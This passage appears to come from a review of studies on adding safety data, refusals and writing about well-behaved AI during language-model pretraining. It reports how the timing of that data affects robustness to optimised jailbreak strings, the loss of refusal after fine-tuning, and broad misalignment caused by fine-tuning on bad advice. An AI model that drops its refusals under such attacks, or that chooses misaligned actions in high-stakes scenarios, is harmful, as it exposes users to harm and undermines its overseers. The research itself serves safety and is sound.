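Sam and colleagues saw the clearest benefit of early safety data after they fine-tuned their 1.7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K. The safety data included example refusals, harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger and, in one version, a special marker scattered through harmful text. With ordinary sampling, the models stayed safest after the maths training when the researchers introduced this data 20% of the way through pretraining. With the decoding method that avoids flagged text, including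 the safety data from the start was again best.

They conclude that starting earlier is generally better, but the earliest start was not always best. When attackers optimised a string of text to break each model, starting after 20% or 60% gave much more protection than the earliest start with the special decoding method, while timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling. These exceptions help answer the objection that an early start simply means more safety data, since here the models with less safety data did better.

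In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues trained their finished 3-billion-parameter models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of the models then followed the intended values less well, but those trained on reflections about values throughout pretraining still did better than those given the reflections only at the end. Refusal weakened much more, and early reflections gave it no clear protection. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data returned the rate to about 2% for every model, so a developer who controls the later training can restore refusal with little extra data.

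The advantage of early reflections also grew with scale. On moral dilemmas with a risky option, it was about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points in the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Both size and token count changed, so either could explain the increase. Still, the results give no sign that longer pretraining weakens values that are part of the pretraining text.

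Pretraining data can also protect refusal against later fine-tuning, at least in small models. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted short safety judgements between passages throughout pretraining and kept the same format in SFT. They first tested this in a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. After harmless fine-tuning, 43% of attacks succeeded on a model trained on filtered data, compared with 2% on the model trained with the judgements. Attacks also succeeded less often on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the judgements on real text, after both harmless and harmful fine-tuning. The baselines had no such judgements in SFT, so some of the improvement may come from SFT rather than pretraining.

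Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the main negative result in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then mid-trained them on another 50 billion. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Before post-training, this model chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the figures were 9% and 34%.

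The timing of the documents mattered little here. Models that had read them throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after post-training. A model that read them only in an extra billion tokens at the end did so 15.2% of the time, despite having read less than a tenth as much synthetic text. This seems to disagree with the synthetic-persona results, but many of the scenarios here closely match the synthetic documents, whereas the early reflections helped most on dilemmas that the training had never targeted.

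Tice and colleagues also tested for elasticity directly by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models stayed at about the level of misalignment they had reached after post-training. The ordinary model is the informative case because post-training had made it safer, so it could have drifted back towards its pretrained level. It did not, which counts against the idea that any further training brings pretrained behaviour back.

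Fine-tuning on harmful data, by contrast, made all four models broadly misaligned with every dataset tested. The team used bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, which is known to make models behave badly in unrelated conversations. None of the pretraining mixes consistently did better than the others. The documents about well-behaved AI had lowered the starting level of misalignment but had not made it harder to raise. The four models had almost the same amount of pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether a later checkpoint would have resisted misalignment any longer than an early one.
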